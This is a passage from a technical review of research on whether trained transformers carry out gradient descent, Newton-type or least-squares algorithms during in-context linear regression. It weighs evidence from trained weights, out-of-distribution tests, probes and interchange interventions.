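Xie and colleagues removed the mismatch by replacing the zero in the query's label slot with a guess, $v \cdot x_{\text{query}}$, where $v$ is one extra trainable vector. A single head then matched the gradient step from $w_*$ in its loss, its predictions and its sensitivity to the query. So the mismatch came from the missing starting guess, and the update itself could still be a gradient step.

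The gap should also shrink as prompts get longer. With standard Gaussian inputs and an unlimited number of examples, the average of $y_i x_i$ equals $w$, so one step from zero has zero error for every value of $w_*$. This seems to conflict with another theorem in the paper, which states that with infinitely long prompts and non-zero $w_*$, the loss has no non-trivial stationary point (a setting of the weights at which its gradient vanishes). A layer with zero error minimizes the loss, so the gradient vanishes there. The experiments with ten examples don't depend on that theorem.

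### Training on the next token

Language models learn by predicting each next token in a sequence, not by answering one query after a list of labelled examples. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this training. Each sequence starts with a vector $x_1$ and continues by the rule $x_{t+1} = W x_t$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix drawn at random for each sequence. Its diagonal entries are complex numbers of size 1, so they rotate each coordinate without changing its size. One layer of linear attention has to predict every next vector, which requires it to estimate $W$ from the sequence so far.

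Zheng and colleagues first prove that the trained layer estimates $W$ by one gradient step from zero on a least-squares loss, and uses the estimate to predict the next vector. The proof assumes that the coordinates of $x_1$ are independent draws from a Gaussian centred on zero, and that training starts from suitable diagonal weights.

However, the resulting predictions are poor, averaging only a fifth of the correct value even with very long sequences. For each coordinate, the layer predicts the correct value multiplied by the square of that coordinate's starting value and divided by five times the variance. With variance 1, a coordinate that starts at 1 gets a fifth of the right answer and one that starts at 2 gets four fifths. Solving for $W$ would get every coordinate right, and requires only dividing one vector by the previous one, coordinate by coordinate. The layer can't divide, so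 the best it can implement is a gradient step that predicts poorly. This supports the view that the one-layer results mostly reflect the architecture.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that when sequences always start with a vector of ones, the trained layer does not end up with the weights for a plain gradient step. It does if the experimenter forces the relevant matrices to stay diagonal during training, which shows how much a theorem can depend on such restrictions. In simulations without the restriction, the matrices had strong diagonals but also many non-zero entries elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a kind of preconditioned gradient descent, but they have no proof of it.

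They conclude that a transformer trained this way will not, in general, perform plain gradient descent. Their proof covers one layer of linear attention and one fixed starting vector. That is enough to refute the claim that next-token training always leads to plain gradient descent, but it does not rule out other versions of gradient descent.

### Softmax attention as a difference of two averages

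Softmax attention is a fairer test than linear attention because the form of the layer no longer builds in a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues got a closer match to gradient descent with two softmax heads than with one, because the unwanted off-diagonal entries of $W_{KQ}$ in the two trained heads were almost equal and opposite and cancelled when added.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, gave a much fuller account of these weights. They trained single layers with one or more softmax heads on prompts of 40 noisy examples in five dimensions, starting from ordinary random weights. In every head, the part of $W_{KQ}$ that compares inputs became a multiple $\omega$ of the identity, and the relevant row of $W_{PV}$ kept only one entry, $\mu$, which multiplies the labels. The whole layer therefore computes

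$$\hat{y} = \sum_{h} \mu_h\, \frac{\sum_i y_i \exp(\omega_h\, x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})}{\sum_i \exp(\omega_h\, x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})}$$

Each fraction is a kernel regressor, an average of the labels that gives more weight to examples similar to the query (or to dissimilar ones, if $\omega_h$ is negative). The trained layer is a sum of these regressors.

With two heads, the values of $\omega$ were about 0.13 and $-0.13$, and those of $\mu$ about 3.5 and $-3.5$. The layer thus takes an average that favours similar examples, subtracts one that favours dissimilar examples, and multiplies the difference by 3.5. For small scores the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the difference becomes approximately

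$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})\cdot x_{\text{query}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the example inputs. This is one gradient step from zero after centring the inputs, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. The trained values give a step size of $2 \times 3.5 \times 0.13 = 0.91$, close to the 0.88 that their theory predicts for these tasks.

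Centring makes little difference on typical training prompts, because the inputs come from a distribution with mean zero. He et al. found that the prediction errors of the trained layer, the plain step and the debiased step coincided. On an off-centre prompt, the two kinds of step differ greatly. In the earlier example, with inputs 1 and 2, labels 3 and 6 and a query of 4, the plain step predicts $30\eta$ and the debiased step predicts $3\eta$. In this case, one can tell which kind of step the layer learned from its weights but not from its errors on training prompts.

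The networks with more heads learned the same predictor. In one network with four heads, two negative heads together acted as one, another head was positive, and the last had almost no effect. The network with a single head learned a different predictor. Its $\omega$ was about 0.52, large enough for the exponential to curve strongly over typical scores, so a gradient step no longer approximates it well. It also had a higher error than the networks with several heads.

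This is better evidence for gradient descent than the linear layer provides. Two softmax heads can compute many functions that aren't gradient steps, including sharply peaked averages that use only the examples nearest the query, and training could have settled on one of those. Instead, $\omega$ first grew and then shrank, and He and colleagues found in their analysis that its best value is close to zero, where the layer behaves like a gradient step. However, the tasks favour this outcome, because the right answer is a linear function of the query and the layer is nearly linear only when the scores are small.

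Even so, the layer is more accurately described as a difference of kernel regressors, because that description holds for all scores, whereas the gradient step is an approximation for small ones. If we make the query ten times longer, a gradient step predicts a value ten times larger. The trained layer's prediction can't always grow that much, because each of its averages must lie between the smallest and largest labels in the prompt.

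### Deeper networks

A network with more layers can use the errors left by earlier steps, so its weights could show a real iterative algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues found the clearest evidence of this in networks that apply one set of weights several times. A network that applied its layer three times had the pattern for gradient descent in its weights, plus extra entries of equal size along the diagonal of $W_{PV}$. These entries change the inputs between steps, as GD++ requires. In a network that applied its layer twice, the researchers could average the trained weights with weights built for GD++ without raising the loss.

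The same test failed for five layers with separate weights. The rescaling that worked for one layer was enough with only some random seeds, and averaging raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to the extra ways separate layers can compensate for each other. Suppose the first layer of one network doubles every input. Scores in the next layer become four times larger, so its weights must be a quarter as large to give the same result. Averaging this network with one that leaves the inputs unchanged gives inputs 1.5 times as long and weights 0.625 times as large, which makes the second layer's update 41% too big. Correcting each layer separately doesn't remove the problem.

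The failed average therefore leaves matching predictions as the main evidence that the five-layer network runs GD++, but it doesn't show that the network runs a different algorithm. A better test would be to search for a rescaling across all five layers that makes the weights agree, which von Oswald and colleagues left to future work.

The theorems also become weaker with depth. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* covers deeper linear networks, but its main results for them allow each layer only one free matrix, which compares inputs with inputs. The paper shows that all such networks run preconditioned gradient descent, and describes training them as a search over gradient-based algorithms. With two such layers, symmetric matrices and standard Gaussian data, the best network uses a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers,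 the paper identifies only critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and these could be worse than the best solution. Under a looser restriction, one critical point corresponds to GD++. In experiments with three layers, training ended with weights of the predicted form and a loss close to zero.

Von Oswald and colleagues also tested a network that could learn how to represent the data. It was trained to fit sine waves from ten points, using a small feed-forward network to transform each point before a layer of linear attention. They compared a version that learned its attention weights with one whose attention weights they fixed to carry out a gradient step. All other weights started from the same random values in both versions. The two versions learned almost the same initial guess and made almost the same correction to it, so learning the attention weights evidently changed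 little. But the attention was again a single linear layer, which can implement few alternatives to a gradient step.

A more revealing experiment would use networks that can easily implement a different algorithm. Networks with layer normalization would qualify, since Hagiwara's construction uses it to compute exact least squares. If training such a network still produced the weights for gradient descent, a lack of alternatives could no longer explain the result. When von Oswald and colleagues added layer normalization to their small networks, both the match with gradient descent and the loss got worse. They suggest that normalization discards information about the size of the inputs and labels.

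## Evidence from inputs unlike the training data

Because the weights of deeper networks are hard to compare, much of the evidence about them comes from out-of-distribution inputs, which are prompts unlike any that the network saw in training, or unlike all but a few. Accurate predictors must agree on familiar prompts but can differ on others. An experimenter can therefore choose prompts on which the candidate algorithms give different predictions, such as ones with larger inputs, and see which algorithm the network follows. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) recommends such tests after finding that a small trained transformer had a low error but might be using any of several solvers.

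If a transformer's predictions clearly differ from those of gradient descent on a prompt unlike the training data, the two compute different functions. A match is most informative when gradient descent predicts badly, because the two can't then match just by both being accurate.

### Larger inputs and larger weights

Von Oswald and colleagues trained their linear attention networks on inputs between −1 and 1, with hidden weights from a standard Gaussian. They then multiplied either the range of the inputs or the hidden weights by a factor $\alpha$ and compared the network's loss with that of gradient descent over 10,000 tasks. For a single layer, the two losses agreed both inside and outside the training range.

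The network and the single gradient step both fail on larger inputs, because a step size tuned to the training range overshoots. On these tasks, the best single step has a mean squared error of about 1.7, which rises to about 67 if the range of the inputs doubles. At the doubled range, always predicting zero would give an error of 13, and least squares would still have no error. The test therefore clearly separates the network from least squares.

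This agreement on larger inputs adds little to the evidence from the weights, however. Linear attention computes a polynomial in the input tokens, and two polynomials that agree exactly on some small region agree everywhere. Since the trained layer's weights nearly equal those of the gradient step, it would have been surprising if their predictions had diverged on larger inputs.

Rescaling the hidden weights by $\alpha$ is a weaker test. It multiplies every label by $\alpha$. Gradient descent, GD++, ridge regression and least squares are all linear in the labels, so their squared errors are multiplied by $\alpha^2$. Passing this test shows only that a network responds linearly to the labels.

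The results for deeper networks were less clear. A network that applied one layer twice still matched GD++ when the researchers rescaled its inputs or weights, and when they drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, which were not used in training. A network with five layers and separate weights for each matched GD++ well near the training range but less well far from it.

Two linear-attention networks that nearly match inside the training range can differ enormously outside it, probably because they compute high-degree polynomials. Each layer triples the degree, so five layers give a polynomial of degree 243, and doubling every token can multiply its highest term by about $10^{73}$. To keep training stable, von Oswald and colleagues limited every token entry to between −10 and 10 after each layer, both in networks with more than two layers and in the algorithms they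 compared with them. This limit makes the losses level off far from the training range, so similar losses there are weak evidence that a network runs the algorithm. The tests also compared average losses instead of predictions, and two bad predictors can have the same average loss while disagreeing on every prompt.

### Can a fixed step size explain failures on large inputs?

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers, which have softmax attention, layer normalization and feed-forward layers. Each prompt contained 40 noiseless examples with 20-dimensional inputs. In one experiment, they multiplied all the inputs in a prompt by a factor between 0.5 and 10 and computed the labels from the rescaled inputs. The errors of least squares and ridge regression hardly changed, but the error of a transformer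 trained at a single scale grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from its training scale.

Someone who thinks transformers run gradient descent can reply that gradient descent with a fixed step size also fails on large inputs, as the one-layer network did. This easily explains why the error grows. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the largest variance in a typical prompt is about 2.9, and the constant step size that converges fastest is about 0.67. If the inputs grow by 2%, gradient descent with this step size no longer converges. If the inputs double, each step multiplies the error along the highest-variance direction by almost 7, and 12 steps multiply it by more than nine billion.

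The reply explains a second result less well. Hill and colleagues trained another transformer on a mixture of inputs at scales 1, 2 and 3, and its error grew much less on unfamiliar scales. A step size small enough to converge at scale 3 is too small at scale 1, where 12 steps would recover only about 60% of the weight along a typical direction. If the network is accurate at all three scales, it must adjust to the size of the inputs in some way. Gradient descent with a step size computed from the prompt could do this, but that differs from the original hypothesis.

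### Directions missing from the training inputs

In their main experiment, Hill and colleagues changed the direction of the inputs instead of their size. They trained a transformer only on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace $A$ of the 20-dimensional input space, but still drew the hidden weights from the full space. They then tested the network on inputs from $A$, from the 10-dimensional subspace $B$ perpendicular to $A$, and from the whole space. In two dimensions, this would mean training on inputs along a horizontal line and testing on inputs along a vertical one.

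The transformer did well on new prompts from $A$ but much worse on prompts from $B$ or the full space. Training for two or three times as long made no appreciable difference. Least squares works on all three kinds of prompt once it has as many examples as there are dimensions in use, which is ten for $A$ or $B$ and 20 for the full space.

The failure on $B$ is especially informative because prompts from $B$ are rotated versions of prompts from $A$. Rotations don't affect plain gradient descent from zero, GD++, ridge regression or least squares, so each method has the same average error on $A$ and $B$, whatever the step sizes and number of steps. A badly tuned step size therefore can't explain the difference between $A$ and $B$. It might explain part of the failure on the full space, where the largest variance in a prompt is about 2.9, compared with the 2.25 typical in $A$. A step size tuned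 for $A$ would overshoot there, and 12 steps would multiply the error along the worst direction by about 30.

### Can a learned preconditioner explain them?

Preconditioned gradient descent can treat directions differently, because its fixed matrix can be, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence*, "adapted to the task distribution". If the network learned this matrix from inputs in $A$, the part that acts on $B$ had no effect on the training loss, so if it started near zero, it may well have stayed there. The network would then ignore any component of an input that lies in $B$ and predict zero for every prompt that lies entirely in $B$.

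Hill and colleagues have a result that bears directly on this reply, although they introduced it for a different purpose. They built blended inputs of the form

$$x = t\,a + (1-t)\,b$$

where $a$ lies in $A$, $b$ lies in $B$, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network's error rose gradually as $t$ fell. They compared it with projected least squares, which drops the $B$ component of every input, keeps the original labels, and fits the rest by least squares. For an equal blend and 40 examples, this method has a mean squared error of about 3.4, compared with 5 for always predicting zero. It has an error because the labels still depend on the components it has dropped, which act as noise.

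Gradient descent also converges to projected least squares if its preconditioner keeps the $A$ component of each step and removes the $B$ component. The weights then stay in $A$. For any $w$ in $A$, the prediction $w \cdot x$ depends only on the $A$ component of $x$, so gradient descent fits the labels using those components alone. Hill and colleagues found that the transformer's errors differed from those of projected least squares, and concluded that it isn't simply running least squares on the part of the input that lies in $A$. This difference is also evidence against the simplest version of the learned-preconditioner reply, if gradient descent is run to convergence.

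The result doesn't rule out other versions of the reply, such as gradient descent that stops early or a preconditioner that is small but not zero on $B$, because these would produce different errors. But the training loss doesn't determine how the preconditioner acts on $B$, so the reply is then too flexible to explain anything on its own. To test it properly, someone would have to estimate the preconditioner from the network's predictions on some blended prompts and then use it to predict the network's errors on others. Hill and colleagues didn't fit a model of this kind.

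The reply works better for a second version of the experiment, which restricted the hidden weights to $A$ and drew the inputs from the full space. The results looked nearly identical, but here the best predictor for the training tasks is projected least squares, which ignores $B$ because the hidden weights have no $B$ component. If the test tasks have weights in $B$, even the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks fails.

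Two results from Hill and colleagues fit this account. They recovered the implicit weight vectors from the network's predictions and found that their average length was 0.35 within the training subspace and 0.04 outside it. They also trained networks on weights from subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions, and the error on familiar tasks levelled off once there were about as many examples as dimensions. Ordinary least squares would need 20 examples in every case. These networks had apparently learned which directions mattered. A preconditioner could encode that information, but ordinary least squares and plain gradient descent have no access to it.

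### The gap to least squares on familiar inputs

Hill and colleagues also compared the transformer with least squares on prompts from the training distribution. With fewer than 20 examples, all the predictors had similar errors. With more examples, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's. They take this as clear evidence that transformers don't emulate least squares, even on data like that used in training.

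The transformer's larger error on noiseless data is evidence against exact least squares, but it doesn't show which approximate method the network uses. Least squares has no error on such data apart from rounding, so any approximation will do much worse. The ridge regression baseline's error was also several orders of magnitude larger than that of least squares, and gradient descent's would be too if it stopped after a few steps. Hill and colleagues also trained a transformer on noisy labels and tested it on noiseless ones. Its error was similar to ridge regression's, as one would expect of a predictor fitted to noisy tasks.

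### Precision and larger labels

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, asked whether transformers meet the standards numerical analysts set for an algorithm. Gradient descent can reach almost any precision with enough steps, and the same procedure works on a wide range of problems.

They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. If each layer carried out one or more steps of an iterative algorithm, extra layers should keep reducing the mean squared error until rounding limits it to around $10^{-14}$. At first, the error fell faster with each added layer than gradient descent's error falls with each step. But 64 layers did hardly better than 32, and the lowest error was about $10^{-8}$. For values around 1, that means about four correct digits instead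 of the seven that rounding allows.

Liu and colleagues infer that transformers aren't learning standard numerical algorithms, but their experiments suggest that imprecise multiplication may be the limitation instead. Gradient descent needs multiplication, and they prove that a single head of softmax attention can't square its inputs exactly. When they trained transformers just to multiply pairs of numbers, an eight-layer network still had an error of about $10^{-6}$. A network built from such parts could follow the steps of gradient descent but stop improving once its multiplication errors became larger than the remaining error in the solution.

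Training also limits precision. Liu and colleagues also used gated convolutions, an architecture that multiplies exactly. When they set the weights by hand, the network ran gradient descent to an error of about $10^{-13}$. But when they trained the same architecture end to end on regression problems, it did no better than the transformers. They traced much of the trouble to the randomness of small training batches, which overwhelms the training signal once the error is tiny. So we can't infer from the stall near $10^{-8}$ which algorithm a network is approximating.

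Their second test gives stronger evidence. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems whose input matrices all had the same largest and smallest singular values, which fixes the range of the variances. They then tested it with larger hidden weights, and therefore larger labels, than in training, but drew the inputs the same way. When the labels were ten times larger, the transformer's mean squared error was about $10^8$ times higher.

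The squared error of a predictor that is linear in the labels would be exactly 100 times higher. The transformer's error grew about a million times more than that, which rules out exact gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares, since all three are linear in the labels.

Neither of the earlier replies helps here. Whether gradient descent with a fixed step size converges depends on the inputs, and Liu and colleagues drew the inputs as before. A learned preconditioner still leaves the predictions linear in the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues' linear attention networks passed the same test when the hidden weights grew, but that result hardly distinguished one algorithm from another. A standard transformer fails the test, which rules out all of those algorithms.

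The GPT-2 architecture probably explains part of the failure on large labels. It applies layer normalization to the final vector before reading out a prediction. This gives the vector a roughly fixed length, which limits the size of the prediction no matter how large the labels are. A network of this design must fail on large enough labels, even if its layers run gradient descent perfectly on smaller ones.

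### Tasks missing from the training data

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that whether transformers learn a general procedure for regression depends on the variety of the training tasks. They drew hidden weight vectors of length 1 from a cap on the surface of a sphere. The cap contains every direction within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, so 90° gives half the sphere and 180° gives all of it. The main experiments used ten dimensions, 50 examples per prompt and ten-layer GPT-2-style networks, with angles from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°.

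Networks trained on tasks from caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks from the cap but poorly on tasks outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well on the entire sphere. With noisy labels, the change came at about 135°. A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, which makes the result seem less impressive, but the change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. It also came at about the same angle in networks with two or three layers. Networks trained on too few distinct tasks failed even on new tasks from inside the cap.

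The successful networks provide some of the best evidence that transformers can learn a general method. Their training loss didn't depend on how they handled tasks outside the cap. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks doesn't handle those tasks, because its prior includes only weight vectors in the cap. For noiseless tasks almost opposite the centre of a 120° cap, the nearest weight vector in the cap is about 55° away, which gives the predictor a mean squared error of at least 0.85. The networks did better than this, so a shared training goal can't explain why they resembled least squares there. They didn't match it exactly, since their error was still above zero after ten noiseless examples, when least squares has no error.

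The networks trained on smaller caps are evidence against a family of algorithms whose prediction, for fixed inputs and a fixed query, is a weighted sum of the labels plus a constant. The family includes least squares, ridge regression, GD++, and gradient descent with any fixed preconditioner and starting weights. For these algorithms, the error on a task $w$ has the form $e \cdot w + c$, where $e$ and $c$ don't depend on $w$. Even a narrow cap contains tasks that vary in every direction, so the error can be zero across the whole cap only if $e$ and $c$ are both zero, which makes it zero for every other task too.

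A small error inside the cap can still grow outside it, but for a 90° cap in ten dimensions, the mean squared error on the opposite task is at most about 50 times the average over the cap. If a network is accurate inside such a cap and its error rises much more than 50-fold outside it, the network can't be running any of these algorithms with a fixed preconditioner.

Ten directions were missing altogether from training in Hill and colleagues' experiments, while Goddard and colleagues' caps leave out many tasks but no directions. A learned preconditioner is therefore a much better explanation for Hill and colleagues' results than for Goddard and colleagues'. Goddard and colleagues instead suggest that Hill and colleagues' networks failed because the test tasks were perpendicular to all of the training tasks. When Goddard and colleagues restricted the inputs to a cap instead of the weights,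 they again found a change from failure to success, at about 105°, but it was much noisier.

### Examples chosen to mislead one predictor

Rescaling the inputs or changing their directions tests a network on broad families of prompts. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) instead uses individual prompts chosen to cause errors. The researchers replaced a few examples in a prompt so that one predictor would give a particular wrong answer, then gave the same prompt to another predictor. Von Oswald also led the original work on gradient descent in transformers.

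If two predictors compute the same function, any prompt that causes an error in one causes the same error in the other. If a prompt doesn't, the functions differ, even if their predictions agree on average on ordinary prompts.

When examples were designed to make one step of gradient descent give a chosen wrong answer, both that step and a trained single layer of linear attention gave almost that answer. This further confirms that the layer runs a gradient step. GPT-2-style transformers of several depths also became less accurate on these prompts, but they didn't give the chosen answer. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these transformers aren't running one step of gradient descent. That is surely right, but the accuracy of such networks on ordinary prompts had already ruled out a single step. Gradient descent with many steps, or GD++, would have been a more serious candidate.

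Anwar and colleagues measured how much the transformers' predictions differed from those of least squares on the altered prompts. The difference grew as the intended answer became less plausible, and it was considerably larger when the examples were designed to mislead a transformer. When they were designed to mislead least squares, only some of the transformers made predictions similar to those of least squares. The transformers seem to have weaknesses that least squares doesn't share.

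When transformers differed only in their random seeds, misleading examples transferred well between networks with three or six layers, but less well as the networks became larger. Larger networks that are about equally accurate on ordinary prompts therefore compute noticeably different functions on unusual ones, so at most one of them could be computing exactly what any given textbook algorithm does.

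This result also weakens the comparison with least squares. If examples don't transfer between two large networks with the same training, their failure to transfer between a large network and least squares is only weak evidence that the two use different algorithms. The two networks might approximate the same algorithm with different errors, and a prompt designed to mislead one network will tend to exploit errors that the other doesn't make. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that the networks may have learned either different algorithms or "different parameterizations of same underlying algorithm". But their introduction describes the behaviour of transformers on such prompts as "mechanistically distinct" from gradient descent and least squares. Transfer tests can't establish this, because they only compare outputs.

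### Approximation over a limited range

The most general reply to these failures is that a network may approximate an algorithm only over a limited range of inputs. A pocket calculator is still adding even though it fails when a sum is too large for its display. Training does not correct the network's behaviour on prompts unlike those in its training data, so its approximation could be excellent on familiar prompts and useless on others.

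An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this reply. They trained a three-layer linear attention network to compute the gradient for a regression problem, given the examples and the current weights. Its average squared error was about $10^{-13}$, close to the limit set by rounding. When they used its output as the gradient in gradient descent, it solved problems like those in the training data almost perfectly. On problems with larger labels, however, it did nearly as badly as the standard transformer, and the weights eventually diverged.

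A network that computes gradients with almost perfect accuracy on familiar problems can still fail the larger-labels test, so failing it doesn't show that the network computes something other than gradients within its training range.

A gated-convolution network with the same training did far better on larger labels, and the degree of the polynomial may again be the reason. The true gradient needs only degree 3, but three layers of linear attention can produce terms of degree 27, compared with 8 for three gated convolutions. Any small leftover high-degree terms would have no noticeable effect in training but would grow quickly as the labels grew.

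The limited-range reply can also explain the stall in precision, the failures on rescaled inputs and on missing directions, and the poor transfer between seeds. It is more plausible than the conclusion in *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) that Hill and colleagues' results are "consistent with memorization in place of algorithm execution". Their networks predicted well on new prompts with new hidden weights, as long as the inputs came from the training subspace, so a network can depend heavily on its training distribution without having memorised individual tasks.

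However, the reply can't explain departures from an algorithm *within* the training range. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on small caps beat least squares on familiar tasks when there were few examples, because they had learned roughly where the hidden weights lay. Hill and colleagues' networks needed only as many examples as the training subspace had dimensions. An approximation to ordinary least squares, or to plain gradient descent from zero, would not use this information about the training tasks. To explain these results, the defender has to propose a different algorithm, such as gradient descent with a learned preconditioner and starting point.

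The reply also makes the claim harder to test, because if every failure is taken to show only where the approximation stops holding, no out-of-distribution result can count against the claim. To avoid this, its defenders would have to say in advance how far the approximation extends and how quickly it should break down. Hill and colleagues' blended inputs would suit such a test well, because they change gradually from familiar prompts to unfamiliar ones. A specific version of preconditioned gradient descent, fitted only to prompts with $t$ near 1, should predict how the network's errors grow as $t$ falls.

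## Evidence from internal states and interventions

Tests on unfamiliar prompts compare only outputs, so even a perfect match would not show how a network computes its predictions. Researchers can also record a network's internal states and compare them with an algorithm's intermediate values. A stronger test is to change a state mid-run and check whether the prediction changes as the algorithm requires.

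### What probes can recover

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from another network's internal states. If it predicts accurately on new prompts, the states contain information about that quantity.

Akyürek and colleagues probed a 16-layer transformer, trained on four-dimensional regression, for the vector $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights. The probes could recover $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12. Small neural network probes recovered both better than linear probes did, so the transformer seems to encode them nonlinearly, unlike the hand-built constructions in the same paper.

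The probes failed on the input layer, so they weren't simply computing the answers from the raw examples. They also did much worse on a control transformer, which had no need to learn from its examples because all its training prompts shared one weight vector.

The order in which the quantities appear is consistent with both gradient descent and matrix inversion. $X^\top y$ is proportional to the first gradient descent step from zero, and the least-squares and ridge formulas both multiply it by a matrix. Akyürek and colleagues chose quantities that they expected both gradient descent and ridge regression to compute, so finding them can't favour either. A probe for $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ would be more informative, because a program that inverts the matrix computes it and gradient descent doesn't.

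Even that probe would not show that the network uses what the probe finds. The network could compute the inverse as a by-product that later layers ignore. A flexible enough probe can also do part of the computation itself. If a layer still holds a clean copy of the examples, such a probe could compute the least-squares weights from them even if the network never does.

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) give a simple case where a network could predict correctly without computing the weight. If $y = wx$ and the network sees one example $(x_1, y_1)$ and a query $x_2$, it could compute $w = y_1/x_1$ and multiply by $x_2$. It could also compute $x_2/x_1$ and multiply by $y_1$, so that no internal state needs to hold $w$. They trained 25 small transformers of different sizes on this one-dimensional task. Probes could usually recover $w$ or its square in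 the larger ones, but could recover neither in many of the smaller ones.

### Progress from layer to layer

If a network runs an iterative algorithm, its provisional answer should improve from layer to layer at the algorithm's rate. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu and colleagues measured this in 12-layer transformers trained the same way as Garg and colleagues'. They froze the network and trained a new output layer on each layer's states, which gave 12 successive predictions per prompt. For each layer, they then found how many steps of each candidate algorithm produced errors most like that layer's.

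One candidate was iterative Newton's method, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

One iteration reduces the fraction of the error remaining along a given direction from $r$ to $r^2$. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each transformer layer made about as much progress as three of these iterations, which would reduce $r$ to $r^8$. Starting from 0.9, one layer would leave 0.43 and a second would leave 0.001. Gradient descent that removes a tenth of the error per step would need 8 steps to match one layer, 64 to match two, and 512 to match three. Fu and colleagues found a similar exponential relation when they compared the layers with gradient descent, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

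Another test used data on which gradient descent converges slowly. The inputs had a variance of 100 along half of their 20 directions and 1 along the other half, and the directions were redrawn for each prompt. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. A learned preconditioner can't explain this result, because no fixed matrix suits every prompt's directions.

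This is strong evidence against one gradient step per layer, with or without a fixed preconditioner, but much weaker evidence for Newton's method. The layers showed the same steady relation to BFGS, another fast method, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate *some* second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient.

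That category is broad. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that it includes GD++. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices. They read an update rule directly from the trained weights and proved that it, too, converges at a second-order rate. Other rules cube the remaining error at each iteration, so two iterations reduce $r$ to $r^9$. That would be hard to distinguish from the $r^8$ of three Newton iterations when the measured rate is only "roughly" three per layer.

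Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run iterative Newton's method, but the trained network can't be using their construction. It needs eight layers for setup and readout, plus one for each iteration, so a 12-layer network would complete only four iterations, far fewer than the 21 that the trained network seems to match.

The measurement method adds some uncertainty. Each new output layer is a probe trained to predict the right answer, so its predictions may be better than anything the network uses at that depth. The comparison is also uninformative in the last few layers, where the transformer and all the good algorithms have nearly converged. Fu and colleagues attribute the slower progress in these layers to a lack of training incentive, and it also fits the precision limit that Liu and colleagues found.

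A more basic problem is that predictions can improve from layer to layer without each one helping to produce the next. A network could compute several corrections from the examples, each independently of the others, and add one in each layer. The sizes of the corrections would then determine how fast its predictions improved.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

To find out whether one state produces the next, an experimenter has to change the first state. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs a network on one input but replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. The paper documenting the software library *pyvene* (2024) uses the prompts "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". If copying a few activations from the second run into the first changes the answer from Madrid to Rome, those activations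 carry the information about the country and the later layers use it. Many papers call this method activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. To test this, the experimenter writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and uses an alignment map to assign each variable to part of the network's internal state. If the algorithm is a causal abstraction under that map, setting a variable to a new value changes the algorithm's output in the same way that the corresponding internal change alters the network's output. This is the strictest relation on the ladder of equivalence, applied to the variables the experimenter has chosen.

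Suppose a one-dimensional regression problem has a true weight of 2, inputs with variance 1 and a step size of 0.5. Each gradient step then halves the remaining error, so the estimated weight goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5. If the experimenter changes the estimate from 1 to 3 before the second step, gradient descent computes the gradient at 3 and moves the estimate halfway back to 2, giving 2.5.

Newton's method, applied directly to the loss, jumps to the minimum from any starting point, so it gives 2. A network that only adds increments computed in advance would add the same 0.5 as before and give 3.5. On ordinary runs, that network and gradient descent produce identical sequences, so observing those runs cannot distinguish them.

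The iterative Newton's method that Fu and colleagues studied behaves differently again, because its state is an estimate of an inverse and not a weight. If the estimate starts at 0.5, the weights are 1 and then 1.5, the same as two successive values in gradient descent. Changing the weight from 1 to 3 corresponds to changing the inverse from 0.5 to 1.5, and the next iteration gives $2(1.5) - 1.5^2 = 0.75$, or a weight of 1.5. That happens to be the same result as with no intervention, so the test would wrongly suggest that the network ignores the state. Replacing the 1 with a 4 avoids the coincidence:

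| Procedure | No change | 1 replaced with 3 | 1 replaced with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Newton's method on the loss | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Iterative Newton, inverse changed to match | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Increments computed in advance | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| State is a by-product that later layers ignore | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

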